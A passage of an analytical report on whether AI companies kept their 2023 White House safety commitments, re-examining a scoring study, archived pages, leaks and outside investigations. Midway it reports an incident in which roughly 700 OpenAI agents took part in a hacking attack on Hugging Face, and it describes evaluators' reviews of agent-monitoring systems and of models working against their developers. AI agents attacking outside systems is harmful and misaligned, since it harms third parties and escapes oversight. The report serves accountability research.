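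The reviewers may have seen a page with a different layout. Anthropic's own archived copy, *Anthropic Voluntary Commitments Web Archive* (Anthropic, 2024), lists the 2023 commitments at the end but has no labels for them either. The copy is marked as last updated on 19 November 2024, but it mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use AI at work that the company launched in February 2025. At least part of the text must therefore be later than the marked date, so the copy cannot show what the page looked like in November 2024 or whether the labels were there before the removal.

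A section heading can mislead in a similar way. In the same archived copy, Anthropic has a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", but none of its six items describes a programme for detecting insider threats. Based on Anthropic's security standard, Wang and colleagues gave it the point for having such a programme, but someone who relied on the tracking page alone would have found no evidence of one.

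These problems also arise when one self-report relies on another. In April 2025, Anthropic sent the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, a report on how it handles AI risks (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic answered the opening questions by referring readers to sections of its own website, which it has since revised. A reader who follows those references today will find a slightly different answer from the one the company gave in 2025.

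Anthropic now offers archived copies for each half-year, starting with the first half of 2025. These help, but copies made twice a year could easily miss a deletion that lasted a few weeks. Reviewers relying on a company's page should save it the day they consult it, preferably through an independent web archive, and record the date. Older copies are worth checking for mentions of events that happened after their stated date.

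### What companies risk

Companies choose what goes into these accounts and face very few consequences for leaving things out. Nobody penalised Amazon for writing about customers' data when the commitment was about model weights. This selectivity matters even more for Wang and colleagues' scores, which were based only on evidence from the companies themselves.

A false statement is riskier. Consumer law may treat it as deception, and advocacy groups look for grounds to complain. Miller reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission, alleging among other things that the company had failed to test and manage its systems effectively. Employees know whether a claim about their own work is true, and leaks have sometimes contradicted companies' public statements. A company caught lying about its safety work would also find it harder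 to persuade governments to let it regulate itself.

The risk of being caught in a falsehood is greatest for precise claims, because they are the easiest to disprove. If a company says that only twelve people can download its model weights, a thirteenth person with access could show that this is false, but nobody could disprove a statement that the company takes security seriously. Precise self-reports are therefore fairly trustworthy, but a cautious lawyer will try to keep them out of the company's replies. The fear of being caught probably prevents many lies, but it also produces a lot of the vague language that reviewers complain about.

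Wang and colleagues quote a typical example, in which a company says it is "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards" and taking part in industry events. They argue that companies that make such statements without proof are in effect judging their own compliance, which makes the commitments less credible. They recommend a standard report, which would at least have made it obvious that Amazon had skipped a question.

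Admissions are easier to trust, since companies rarely invent facts that make them look worse. A year and a half after promising regular reports on its models, Inflection told the Brennan Center that it planned to publish them and that it had no formal watermarking system. The lack of a watermarking system breaks the fifth commitment only if Inflection's systems produce sound or images. The lack of reports is harder to excuse, because the sixth commitment also covers text models. Inflection's only obvious defense would be that it had released no new model within that commitment's scope.

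## Which practices cannot be checked from outside, and how do they come to light?

Outsiders can see very little of how the companies keep their promises to protect model weights, detect insider threats, test models in depth, and share sensitive information with governments or rivals. A company's silence about these practices is weak evidence of whether it follows them, and most of what outsiders do learn comes from leaks, incidents and investigations.

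### Security of model weights

Wang and colleagues split the third commitment into three questions: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its model weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it restricts the weights to relevant staff. The sixteen companies together earned 8 of 48 points, or 17%. OpenAI and Microsoft got two points each for describing secure research environments and access controls. Anthropic also got two, one of them for disclosing an insider-risk programme, which no other company did. Amazon and Google got one each, and the other eleven got none.

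In the published version, Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9% in one place. That cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none earned more than two points, because the other five could then have earned at most 10 of the 48 points, or 20.8%.

Some of the zeros for protecting model weights are less alarming than they look. Meta and Stability AI scored zero, but they publish the weights of some of their leading models, and the commitment covers only unreleased weights, so it stops applying to those models once they are released. Inflection also scored zero, although it described some safeguards for its weights to the Brennan Center a few weeks after the reviewers stopped collecting evidence. Even Anthropic did not receive the point for restricting access, though it would be very surprising if every employee there could download Claude's weights.

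An outsider sees, at best, a blog post or a security policy. An inspector would need the list of accounts that can read the model weights, the logs showing who used them, and the job descriptions that justify each person's access. The results of mock attacks would also help, since a competent hacker may quickly get around even strict rules.

Publishing all this would give a thief a list of people to bribe and weak points to attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that, because at least one company met each indicator, the others could probably disclose as much.

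The reply is a fair reason to think that a company can admit to having access controls without obvious harm, but a description general enough to be safe is usually too general to show whether the controls work. Outsiders might not hear about a theft either, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce what happened.

A better compromise is an independent attestation, a short public statement by an outside examiner who has seen the confidential records. The examiner could safely give the dates of the inspection, the models it covered and the kind of attacker the mock attacks imitated. The examiner would then state a conclusion, for instance that everyone with access needed it for their job, and could give the number of any exceptions without naming the people or systems involved. The statement would have to address the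 third commitment directly.

Companies worry that outside examiners could take secrets to competitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, argues against this kind of objection in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, pointing out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

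An examiner also needs to be independent. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work and that the two firms already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the job well, but a clean report from it would persuade fewer people than one from a more independent evaluator.

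Every examiner who holds confidential material is another target for thieves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that it had two notable security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. An examiner who inspected records at the company's offices and took nothing away would pose less of this risk.

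### Insider threats

An insider-threat programme is even harder to see than access controls, because it consists largely of a company watching its own staff. Job advertisements sometimes offer an indirect sign. Wang and colleagues include a 2024 article called "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees" in their references, but OpenAI got no point for having a programme. That seems right, since a company may never fill a post it advertises, and the person it hires may deal with something else.

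An inspector could quickly establish whether a programme exists by asking who runs it, what it costs and which alerts it has produced. Finding out whether it works takes more effort. The most direct test would be to ask a trusted employee to try to copy the weights without permission and see whether anyone notices.

If the company disclosed its detection rules, a dishonest employee could learn what to avoid, and disclosing case files would expose private information about people who may have done nothing wrong. The company could still safely publish that it has a programme and when an outsider last tested it. The number of investigations would be much less helpful, because a high figure could mean either that there are many thieves or that the security team is quick to suspect people.

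Monitoring employees to catch spies also conflicts with public accountability, because it can expose someone who is telling a journalist about a safety problem.

### Depth of red-teaming

Red-teaming leaves more public evidence, but a report on it can confirm that tests took place without showing how much time and what access the testers had, or whether their findings could have delayed the release. The best-known example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024.

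OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out that August, nearly three months after the model's launch. In it, the company reports working with more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases from early March to late June, with ten people in the first phase and 65 in each of the last two. OpenAI says their findings led to further tests and sometimes to new training data. Its account of this work omits the testers' hours and whether any finding could have delayed the launch.

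A month before the card came out, the Washington Post had reported on another part of the testing, in an article that the Sun Journal republished. Three people familiar with the matter said some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks so the company could meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the product before the tests began, and the testers fitted the tests into a single week.

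OpenAI did not dispute the length of the testing. A representative of the team responsible said a week had been enough, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and "just not the best way to do it". He described dry runs in the weeks beforehand and human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had tested extensively, inside and outside the company, to comply with the White House commitments. She also said it had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future.

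The system card and the leak are compatible because they describe different tests. The outside red-teaming lasted almost four months, continued after the launch and focused on the model's speech, whereas OpenAI rushed the catastrophic-risk tests of the final model, finishing them in a week according to the newspaper. Someone who read only one of the two sources could wrongly assume that its timeline applied to all the testing.

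It is hard to call the rushed week a breach, because the first commitment sets no minimum time for testing, and a week may have been adequate if the earlier version had passed comfortably. But the companies promised significant attention to weapons and hacking risks, and some of OpenAI's safety staff thought the schedule had made that harder. An outsider could not have learned of their doubts from a list of completed tests.

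*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions that would help an inspector, including what the team is testing, which kind of attacker and which vulnerability it has in mind, how many of its members come from outside the company, and how it will judge success. For the White House commitments, an inspector should also ask how many hours the testers worked, whether they could use a version without safeguards, and what the people who approved the release knew about the results.

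Most of the answers would be safe to publish. A successful method for getting weapons advice from a model should stay private, but revealing how many days testers spent looking for one would not help anyone build a weapon. Disclosing the one-week schedule would mainly have embarrassed OpenAI. Security is therefore a much weaker excuse for silence about red-teaming than for silence about model weights.

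Some practices come to light when a journalist asks about them. When Transformer asked Meta whether it tested its models' ability to copy themselves, a spokesperson said the company did not specifically test for this. Meta did assess whether its models could hack on their own, which could be a precursor. Because the first commitment names self-replication, critics had a definite answer to argue about.

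### Information shared in private

Outsiders can usually see that a company belongs to a forum, but not what it tells the other members. A company could have attended every meeting of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, to which all the signatories belonged, without mentioning any dangerous test results. Wang and colleagues therefore did not count membership as proof of sharing information with the government. They required evidence that non-public information passed through the consortium, and they found none.

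They were more generous about the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Membership was the main reason that seven companies passed the question about sharing information on risks. The Forum publishes technical reports, but these cannot show what members tell each other in confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether a member sends regular warnings or only reads those sent by others.

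OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements to let the Institute examine their models are better evidence, but they do not show how often officials used that access or whether the companies disclosed problems that officials had not already found.

Information sharing is easier to inspect in one respect, because somebody outside the company knows whether it happened. An inspector could compare the company's record of warnings sent with the recipients' records of warnings received. The dates would matter most, because a warning about a way to bypass safeguards is much less useful if it arrives months after the company discovered the problem.

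Publishing the warnings themselves could spread an attack before anyone had fixed the flaw. It could also breach a promise to a government or competitor and make companies less willing to share next time. Companies could more safely publish a yearly count of warnings by subject, confirmed by the recipients. A low count, however, could mean that a company had few problems to warn about.

### How hidden practices become public

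Whistleblowers are the best source on matters that staff see every day, such as deadlines and resources. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites insiders who say the company never delivered computing power it had promised for work on the most dangerous kind of AI. That promise was separate from the White House commitments, but it concerned resources for safety research, which the seventh commitment leaves vague and companies rarely disclose. Other OpenAI insiders publicly warned that year of "a culture of recklessness and secrecy", according to a New York Times report quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

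Leaks are often anonymous and one-sided. The GPT-4o account is unusually good evidence because OpenAI's representative confirmed the central fact and disputed only whether it mattered.

Speaking out can also be risky. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, fewer leaks may come from OpenAI whether or not its practices improve.

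Court cases can produce emails and logs that journalists cannot force a company to release. But cases are slow, judges may seal the documents, and lawyers ask only about what matters to their case. California's suit against OpenAI could eventually produce records of how the company monitored its AI agents, but the state has no obvious reason to ask what OpenAI has told Google about new risks.

Official inquiries have similar powers and limits. The Federal Trade Commission can compel OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents, as it did with its October 2026 subpoenas, but it may close an investigation without publishing them. And because it is enforcing consumer law, it could learn a great deal about a company's security without deciding whether the company kept its promises to the White House.

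Security incidents can reveal what a company already knew. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that an internal team had noticed early signs in late May of the trouble that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. Without the attack, the public might never have learned this. But companies do not have to report every incident. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told the New York Times that he believed the episode was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting was still voluntary.

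Investigators with access can find things that nobody has leaked or published. Before the outside review of the Hugging Face incident, the public account was that one or two AI agents had taken part. The investigators found that roughly 700 had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

How much such investigators can learn depends on the terms they accept. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators must be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data to investigate thoroughly. The table compares four arrangements from 2026. The details of Anthropic's arrangement come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and those of Apollo Research's come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

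| Arrangement | Access | What the public gets | Can the outsiders discuss redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face incident | Three researchers, six days on site; OpenAI limited the scope to one week of a two-month episode | A 91-page report | Yes; the report notes important redactions |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, on its system for monitoring agents | One researcher from each, under escort, from 21 July to 11 August | A broad summary; OpenAI got the full 61 pages | No |
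| Apollo Research at OpenAI, on whether models could work against their developers | Six people for four months | Two reports | Yes, including how redactions affect the conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, on risks, incidents and practices | Six researchers with roughly an employee's access | METR's own assessments, which Anthropic cannot block | Yes, without revealing the removed material |

The last column matters because, if assessors cannot mention redactions, a complete summary and a heavily censored one look the same. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states near the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to the paper's conclusions except where noted, so readers can judge how far to trust the rest.

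Time on site also affects how much reviewers can learn. Cotra told the New York Times that her team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over their six days in the building, and that they understood some of the main facts only on the last day. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the review had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part.

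Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The restriction on publishing protects OpenAI from careless remarks by its staff, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that exposed the GPT-4o schedule.

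None of the three OpenAI arrangements appears to cover model-weight security or insider-threat programmes. Anthropic's arrangement seems broad enough to include them, but whether it does depends on what METR chooses to examine.

### Why the evidence is lopsided

Most of these sources reveal failures much more readily than compliance. Employees have little reason to risk their jobs to tell a reporter that access logs were in order, and a company that protects its model weights well creates no incident to investigate. Planned inspections are the main exception, since an examiner can report a good result as easily as a bad one.

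The chance that a failure becomes public also varies between companies. Suppose two companies each fall short ten times, but the public learns of five failures at the first and one at the second. The first looks five times worse, although the two behaved equally badly.

OpenAI is probably more like the first company. It makes one of the best-known AI products, journalists follow it closely, and several former employees have criticised it publicly. Most of the leaks and investigations described here concern OpenAI, but this does not show that its private conduct was worse than that of Palantir or Cohere, whose safety testing rarely makes the news. OpenAI also had the highest score, 83%, in Wang and colleagues' review of public documents.

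Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company did not lose points for having talkative staff. But this also meant that a well-supported account of rushed testing could not affect its score. A reviewer could instead use leaks to judge the events they describe and leave them out of comparisons between companies.

Letting investigators in can put a company at a similar unfair disadvantage. OpenAI admitted the investigators who found that the Hugging Face incident was far larger than the public had thought, and a company that kept them out would have faced less criticism. Comparing the companies' known failures can therefore mislead if the comparison ignores which of them agreed to an inspection.

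## How did reviewers' choices change the verdicts?

Before scoring any company, Wang and colleagues had to settle many questions the White House had left open, and another careful reviewer could have settled some of them differently. They published a score and a reason for each of their 480 judgments, so readers can alter one decision at a time and see which results change.

The reviewers scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. They took evidence only from the companies' own documents, up to 31 December 2024, and gave a zero when those documents did not address an indicator. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they considered only the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1, Meta's Llama 3.3 or Microsoft's Phi-4.

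OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic had 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. IBM was next with 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The recalculated scores below come from the points in the study's preprint, which the researchers posted online with a table of scores for each company. The researchers did not publish the recalculated scores. The preprint's summary chart and company tables show different points for Palantir and Salesforce, and the recalculations use the chart for both companies unless stated otherwise.

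### Two ways to offer a bounty

A company can keep the fourth commitment by offering a new bounty for its AI systems or by adding those systems to an existing programme. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company had to do both to get full marks. In their list of indicators, they quote the two halves of the commitment's sentence separately and replace the word "or" with an ellipsis.

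Five companies did what they had promised but got half marks, because reviewers gave one point for setting up a new bounty and another for extending an existing programme. Inflection earned the first point by running a closed pilot in which it invited security researchers to look for flaws, but it had no existing programme to extend. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta earned the second point by adding AI systems to their existing programmes, but lost the first because they had not set up new ones.

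If either option is enough, eight of the sixteen companies pass, including all seven that signed in July 2023, and the average for this commitment rises from 34% to 50%. Merging the two indicators into one also puts Google level with Anthropic in the overall scores, at 79%.

Some of the zeros were close calls. Cohere described an invitation-only bounty but earned no point because it gave too little information about the programme, while Anthropic earned a point for an invitation-only programme. Apple extended its bounty to Private Cloud Compute, its system for private AI processing. The reviewers counted that system towards Apple's point for advancing privacy but decided that a bounty on it did not cover AI systems.

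What a bounty pays for probably matters more than whether it is new. The commitment gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of the weaknesses that outsiders should report. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded problems such as jailbreaks from their programmes. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thought the commitment's vague wording arguably allows this. On the rubric, Microsoft got both points, and Google and Meta got one each. Google and Meta lost their other point because they had extended old programmes instead of starting new ones, not because of the exclusions.

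A stricter reviewer could fail all three companies because their bounties don't pay for reports of unsafe behaviour, which the commitment gives as an example. At most five companies (31%) would then pass. The rubric is inconsistent on this point. Wang and colleagues required a new bounty to reward reports of "model vulnerabilities and safety issues", but they accepted an existing programme if the company had added any part of its flagship model or any further category of flaw.

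OpenAI got full marks, and both points rest on the company's 2023 announcement of its bounty programme. The stated reason for the second point is that OpenAI "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues", but the announcement of a new programme is weak evidence that the company later expanded it. The two options are also hard to tell apart for a company that sells little except AI, since almost any bounty it offers will involve an AI system.

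To check OpenAI's full marks for its bounty programme, a reviewer would need the programme's terms, which would show whether it paid for reports of unsafe model behaviour or only for ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' payment details. If it paid only for ordinary flaws, a strict reading would remove both points and leave OpenAI with 23, one fewer than Anthropic. OpenAI's first place therefore depends partly on what reviewers think a bounty should cover.

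### Promises that do not apply

The fifth commitment, on watermarking and provenance, covers AI-generated sound and images. Wang and colleagues treated eight of the sixteen companies as producing neither and gave them full marks by default. This is sensible as a judgment of compliance, because a company that makes no images cannot break a promise to label them. But it makes the commitment's average misleading. That average, 92%, is the highest of any commitment, and 33 of the 59 points behind it went to companies for content that their models did not make.

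The researchers acknowledge the problem and give a separate figure of 83.9% for companies that produce sound or images. That matches 26 of 31 possible points, which excludes the audio point Amazon received because its Nova models have no audio. The commitment still has the highest average, although Apple scored zero on it.

Leaving these default points out of the overall scores lowers the average company's score from 52% to 48%. The change is largest for companies that had few other points. Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Adobe all scored 37% in the published ranking. Without the default points, the first three fall to 27%, while Adobe, which makes image generators and earned its points for labelling their images, stays at 37%.

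The researchers did the reverse for model-weight security. They argue that this commitment made little sense for companies that largely do not develop models, but they gave such companies zeros for it in their summary. Palantir's scores conflict within the same document. It has no points in the summary chart but all three in its own table, with the explanation that it "is not a frontier model developer to our knowledge". Scale AI, which is also not mainly a model developer, got no such credit in either place.

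Palantir's overall score depends heavily on what a reviewer does with promises that don't apply to it.

| Treatment of provenance | Treatment of weight security | Palantir's score |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks by default | Full marks by default | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Full marks by default | Left out | 11 of 27 (41%) |
| Full marks by default | Zero | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Left out | Left out | 7 of 23 (30%) |

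Leaving out both is the fairest option because it measures only how Palantir handled promises it could keep or break. It is also the least favorable to Palantir. The combination in the summary chart is the hardest to defend because it gives the company credit for having no image generator but marks it down for having no frontier model.

### How much evidence is enough?

The reviewers did not always apply the same threshold when scoring yes-or-no indicators. For example, the commitment calls for a detailed testing regime for all major public releases, drawing on independent experts. But Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming solely by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a single event in 2023. Wang and colleagues scored Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI on flagship models that came out in 2024, so those models could not have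 been tested at the event.

IBM hired another company to red-team its Granite models, and Inflection reported commissioning outside experts. Neither received the point, because they gave too few details. A reviewer might well have given both the point if they cared more about whether outsiders had tested the product than about how fully the company described the testing.

Amazon's table contradicts itself on external red-teaming. The entry for it reads "No relevant evidence found", but a later entry, on reporting test results, records that Amazon described using both internal and external red-teaming. That description might not be enough to earn the point, but it is relevant evidence.

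The reviewers set a much higher threshold for reporting safety evaluations than the text does. The sixth commitment calls for companies to report the evaluations they conducted, but the reviewers gave the point only for evaluations of severe risks, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or harm to children. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published some safety test results and got zero.

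The higher bar is reasonable because a developer should not get credit for transparency by testing only for rude language. But a company that ran no weapons tests and reported the tests it did run has kept the reporting promise. If it broke a promise, it was the one about red-teaming. Under the literal wording, ten companies pass this indicator instead of five, and Microsoft ties with Google.

The reviewers set a lower bar for some companies when they scored reporting of a model's limitations. Cohere got the point for listing the languages its model supports, and Google got it for a short section at the end of its Gemini report. OpenAI got no point because its system card for o1 described several safety challenges but, in the reviewers' view, did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively. OpenAI's zero might show that it broke its promise to report limitations, but it is much weaker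 evidence of that given how little Cohere did to earn the point.

No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI's "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact". OpenAI and Microsoft had started a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but Wang and colleagues did not accept it as evidence for OpenAI because the fund's description covered only capabilities. They therefore required all four items in a loosely worded list. A more lenient reader would have accepted the fund, and at least one company would then have met this part of the eighth commitment.

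### Vague aims and conflicting conduct

The seventh commitment is so broad that the reviewers had to decide for themselves most of what it required. For protecting children, they accepted any constructive step, so Meta received the point despite their own concern about its end-to-end encryption. They say they wanted a consistent minimum standard.

A reviewer could instead ask whether Meta protects children on balance. That seems closer to what parents would want to know, but the reviewer would have to weigh the benefits of private messaging against crimes that go undetected, and reasonable people could easily disagree. Without the point, Meta's score falls only from 67% to 63% and stays well ahead of IBM's.

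The reviewers were much stricter about trust and safety teams. They required a company to name such a team and show that the team had enough resources or authority. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee and Microsoft had a responsible AI council, but neither counted. In the text of the study, only Google and Inflection pass, Inflection because it said its safety team could block malicious users. It is strange that a small company did better than OpenAI and Microsoft on this point, and the result probably reflects the names companies give their teams more than the power those teams have.

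Research was also hard to judge. Apple earned the point for AI safety research with a paper on reducing toxic language. Adobe's work on bias and fairness earned nothing because Wang and colleagues did not consider it safety research. The headline of the seventh commitment covers research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but none of the commitment's four indicators measures research on bias, so Adobe got no credit for this work.

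### One model and one date

Scoring only flagship models made the work manageable, but the commitments cover every model in scope. A company could publish an excellent report on its best-known model and nothing on its next three. The researchers acknowledge that other models may also be in scope.

Keeping to one model was also hard. The reviewers scored Google on Gemini 1.0, although Google had released newer versions by the end of 2024. For two of Google's points, on appropriate and inappropriate uses, they cited the model card and prohibited-use policy for Gemma, a separate family of downloadable models. Google could probably have pointed to similar documents for Gemini. But if a reviewer applied the flagship rule strictly and withheld both points, Google would fall from 77% to 70%, below Microsoft.

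The reviewers in effect scored Microsoft partly as a developer and partly as a seller of another company's models. Microsoft's flagship was Phi-4, a language model that doesn't make images, but Microsoft's evidence for labelling images concerns pictures made with DALL-E, an OpenAI model it offers to customers. The score would be the same without this evidence, because Microsoft would get the points by default.

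The cut-off date explains one apparent conflict between reviewers. In March 2025, Transformer accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The study, published later that year, gave Google six of the seven points for public reporting. Both verdicts can be right, because the study's reviewers stopped collecting evidence before Google released the model.

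A date limit is hard to enforce on web pages that companies can edit. The study's reference list gives 24 May 2025 as the date the researchers consulted several pages, including Amazon's and Microsoft's bounty terms. The terms may have been the same in December, but no one can confirm that from pages read in May.

The common date also gave the July 2023 signatories seventeen months to comply and Apple only five. This may partly explain Apple's 13% score, though several of the things it had not published, such as the intended uses of its models, would take less than five months to write.

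### Points or commitments?

A company's overall score depends on how much weight each commitment gets. The main ranking weights all 30 indicators equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, makes up 23% of the total, and bug bounties, with two, make up 7%. Wang and colleagues also report each company's average score across the eight commitments, which gives each commitment a weight of 12.5%.

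Google leads Microsoft by 77% to 73% when each indicator has equal weight, but Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% when each commitment has equal weight. Microsoft's full marks for bounties count for much more in the second calculation. Google got half marks for bounties because it extended an existing programme. If extending a programme also earned full marks, Google's average across the eight commitments would rise to 78%, above both Microsoft and Anthropic.

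| Company | Indicators count equally | Commitments count equally | Either kind of bounty is enough (indicators equal) | Default provenance points left out (indicators equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% | 83% | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| Google | 77% | 72% | 79% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 74% | 72% | 73% |
| Meta | 67% | 63% | 69% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 61% | 69% | 66% |
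| IBM | 53% | 44% | 55% | 46% |
| Palantir | 37% | 31% | 38% | 27% |
| Apple | 13% | 11% | 14% | 13% |

Neither weighting reflects how much harm a broken promise could do. A point for listing prohibited uses, which fifteen companies earned, counts as much as a point for having a programme to detect insider threats. A reviewer worried mainly about stolen models would give much more weight to the third commitment, and one worried about discrimination would give more to the sixth and seventh. The White House did not rank the commitments, so each reviewer has to choose the weights, and equal weights are also a choice, although they are the easiest to explain.

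### How often did the scorers agree?

The two researchers who separately scored every company agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 75.6%, but some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is zero when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and one when they always agree.

Wang and colleagues do not report kappa, and calculating it requires knowing how often each scorer said yes. Half the time is a reasonable guess for both, since 52% of the final answers were yes. At that rate, they would agree by chance on half the answers, and kappa would be (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.51, meaning that the scorers achieved roughly half of the possible improvement on chance. Nearby rates give similar results.

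The researchers describe their agreement as substantial. By a common rule of thumb for kappa, substantial agreement starts at 0.61, and values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate. Moderate agreement is respectable for a first attempt to score such vague promises. All four researchers settled each dispute by discussion, but this doesn't show that another team would have reached the same verdicts.

The 117 disputed answers make up 24% of the total. If every dispute had ended in a yes, the average score would have been 24 percentage points higher than if every dispute had ended in a no. Disputed answers averaged about seven per company. But only one point separates OpenAI from Anthropic, Anthropic from Google, and Google from Microsoft, so the order of the top four is not reliable.

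Agreement between the two scorers would not prove that the criteria were right, because both could have accepted the 2023 red-teaming event as proof of a testing regime.

### Four averages for one study

The average company score was 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on the version of the study, and 48% when the eight commitments count equally. Wang and colleagues posted the study on 11 August 2025 and revised it on 24 September, giving the average as 53% in the revised version's summary. They gave it as 52% in an abstract for the NeurIPS conference. In the version for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, they gave 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the text.

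The points in the preprint's summary chart add up to 251 of 480, or 52.3%. The company tables add up to 256, or 53.3%, because they include Palantir's three default points for weight security, which the chart leaves out, and give Salesforce two more points than the chart does. Neither total matches the 54% figure.

Palantir's default points probably also explain the impossible average of 22.9% for weight security in the conference version. That figure is 11 of 48 points, the eight that other companies earned plus Palantir's three. The researchers seem to have counted Palantir's points in the average while still listing it among the companies with zero. They do not explain the figure.

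The preprint's text and summary chart give different scores. In the text, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tie for first place at 83.3%, and Google has 80%. In the chart, Anthropic has 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The text of the conference version matches the chart for these companies. A journalist would have ranked Microsoft above Google using the preprint's text but below it using the chart.

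These are small errors in a project with 480 judgments, and they are visible only because the researchers published so much of their work. But because of them, anyone who quotes a score should say which edition it comes from.

### Results that survive

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association for leading developers, take the top six places under every choice tested here. This result is partly circular, because membership itself earned each company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Removing those two indicators narrows the gap but doesn't eliminate it. The lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, then have 64%, compared with 57% for Salesforce, the highest-scoring company outside the Forum, even using the more generous points in its company table.

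Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average than those that signed in September (69% against 42.5%). But Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Frontier Model Forum, scored 37%, below the September average. Being a large developer with established safety publications seems to matter more than signing early.

Weight security has the lowest average however reviewers treat Palantir. The average is 17% if Palantir gets a zero, 18% if it is left out, and 23% if it gets full marks by default. If Scale AI also got full marks by default, the average would rise to 29%, still below the 31% for bounties under the strict reading that fails Google, Meta and Microsoft. These averages reflect only the evidence that companies published.

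Apple stays last throughout, and no company gets a perfect score. OpenAI's lead, the order of the next three companies, and the exact average all depend on choices that reasonable reviewers could make differently.

### Where reviewers disagreed

Wang and colleagues write that their findings largely agree with those of MIT Technology Review, which found more evidence of progress on red-teaming than on information sharing, public reporting and help for outsiders who report flaws. Their scores for the six companies that answered the magazine do not fit that claim well. Those companies average 67% on red-teaming, lower than their averages for information sharing (83%), public reporting (81%) and reporting by outsiders (75%).

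The two reviews measured different things. The magazine considered whether companies had taken steps, and every company could describe some testing. The researchers awarded one of the three red-teaming points only to companies that covered every listed risk, and only two earned it. They also gave every company an easy point for belonging to an information-sharing forum. The percentages for different commitments therefore depend on how hard the indicators were as well as how much the companies did.

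Similar differences explain most of the other conflicts between reviewers.

| Case | Score on the rubric | Another verdict | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
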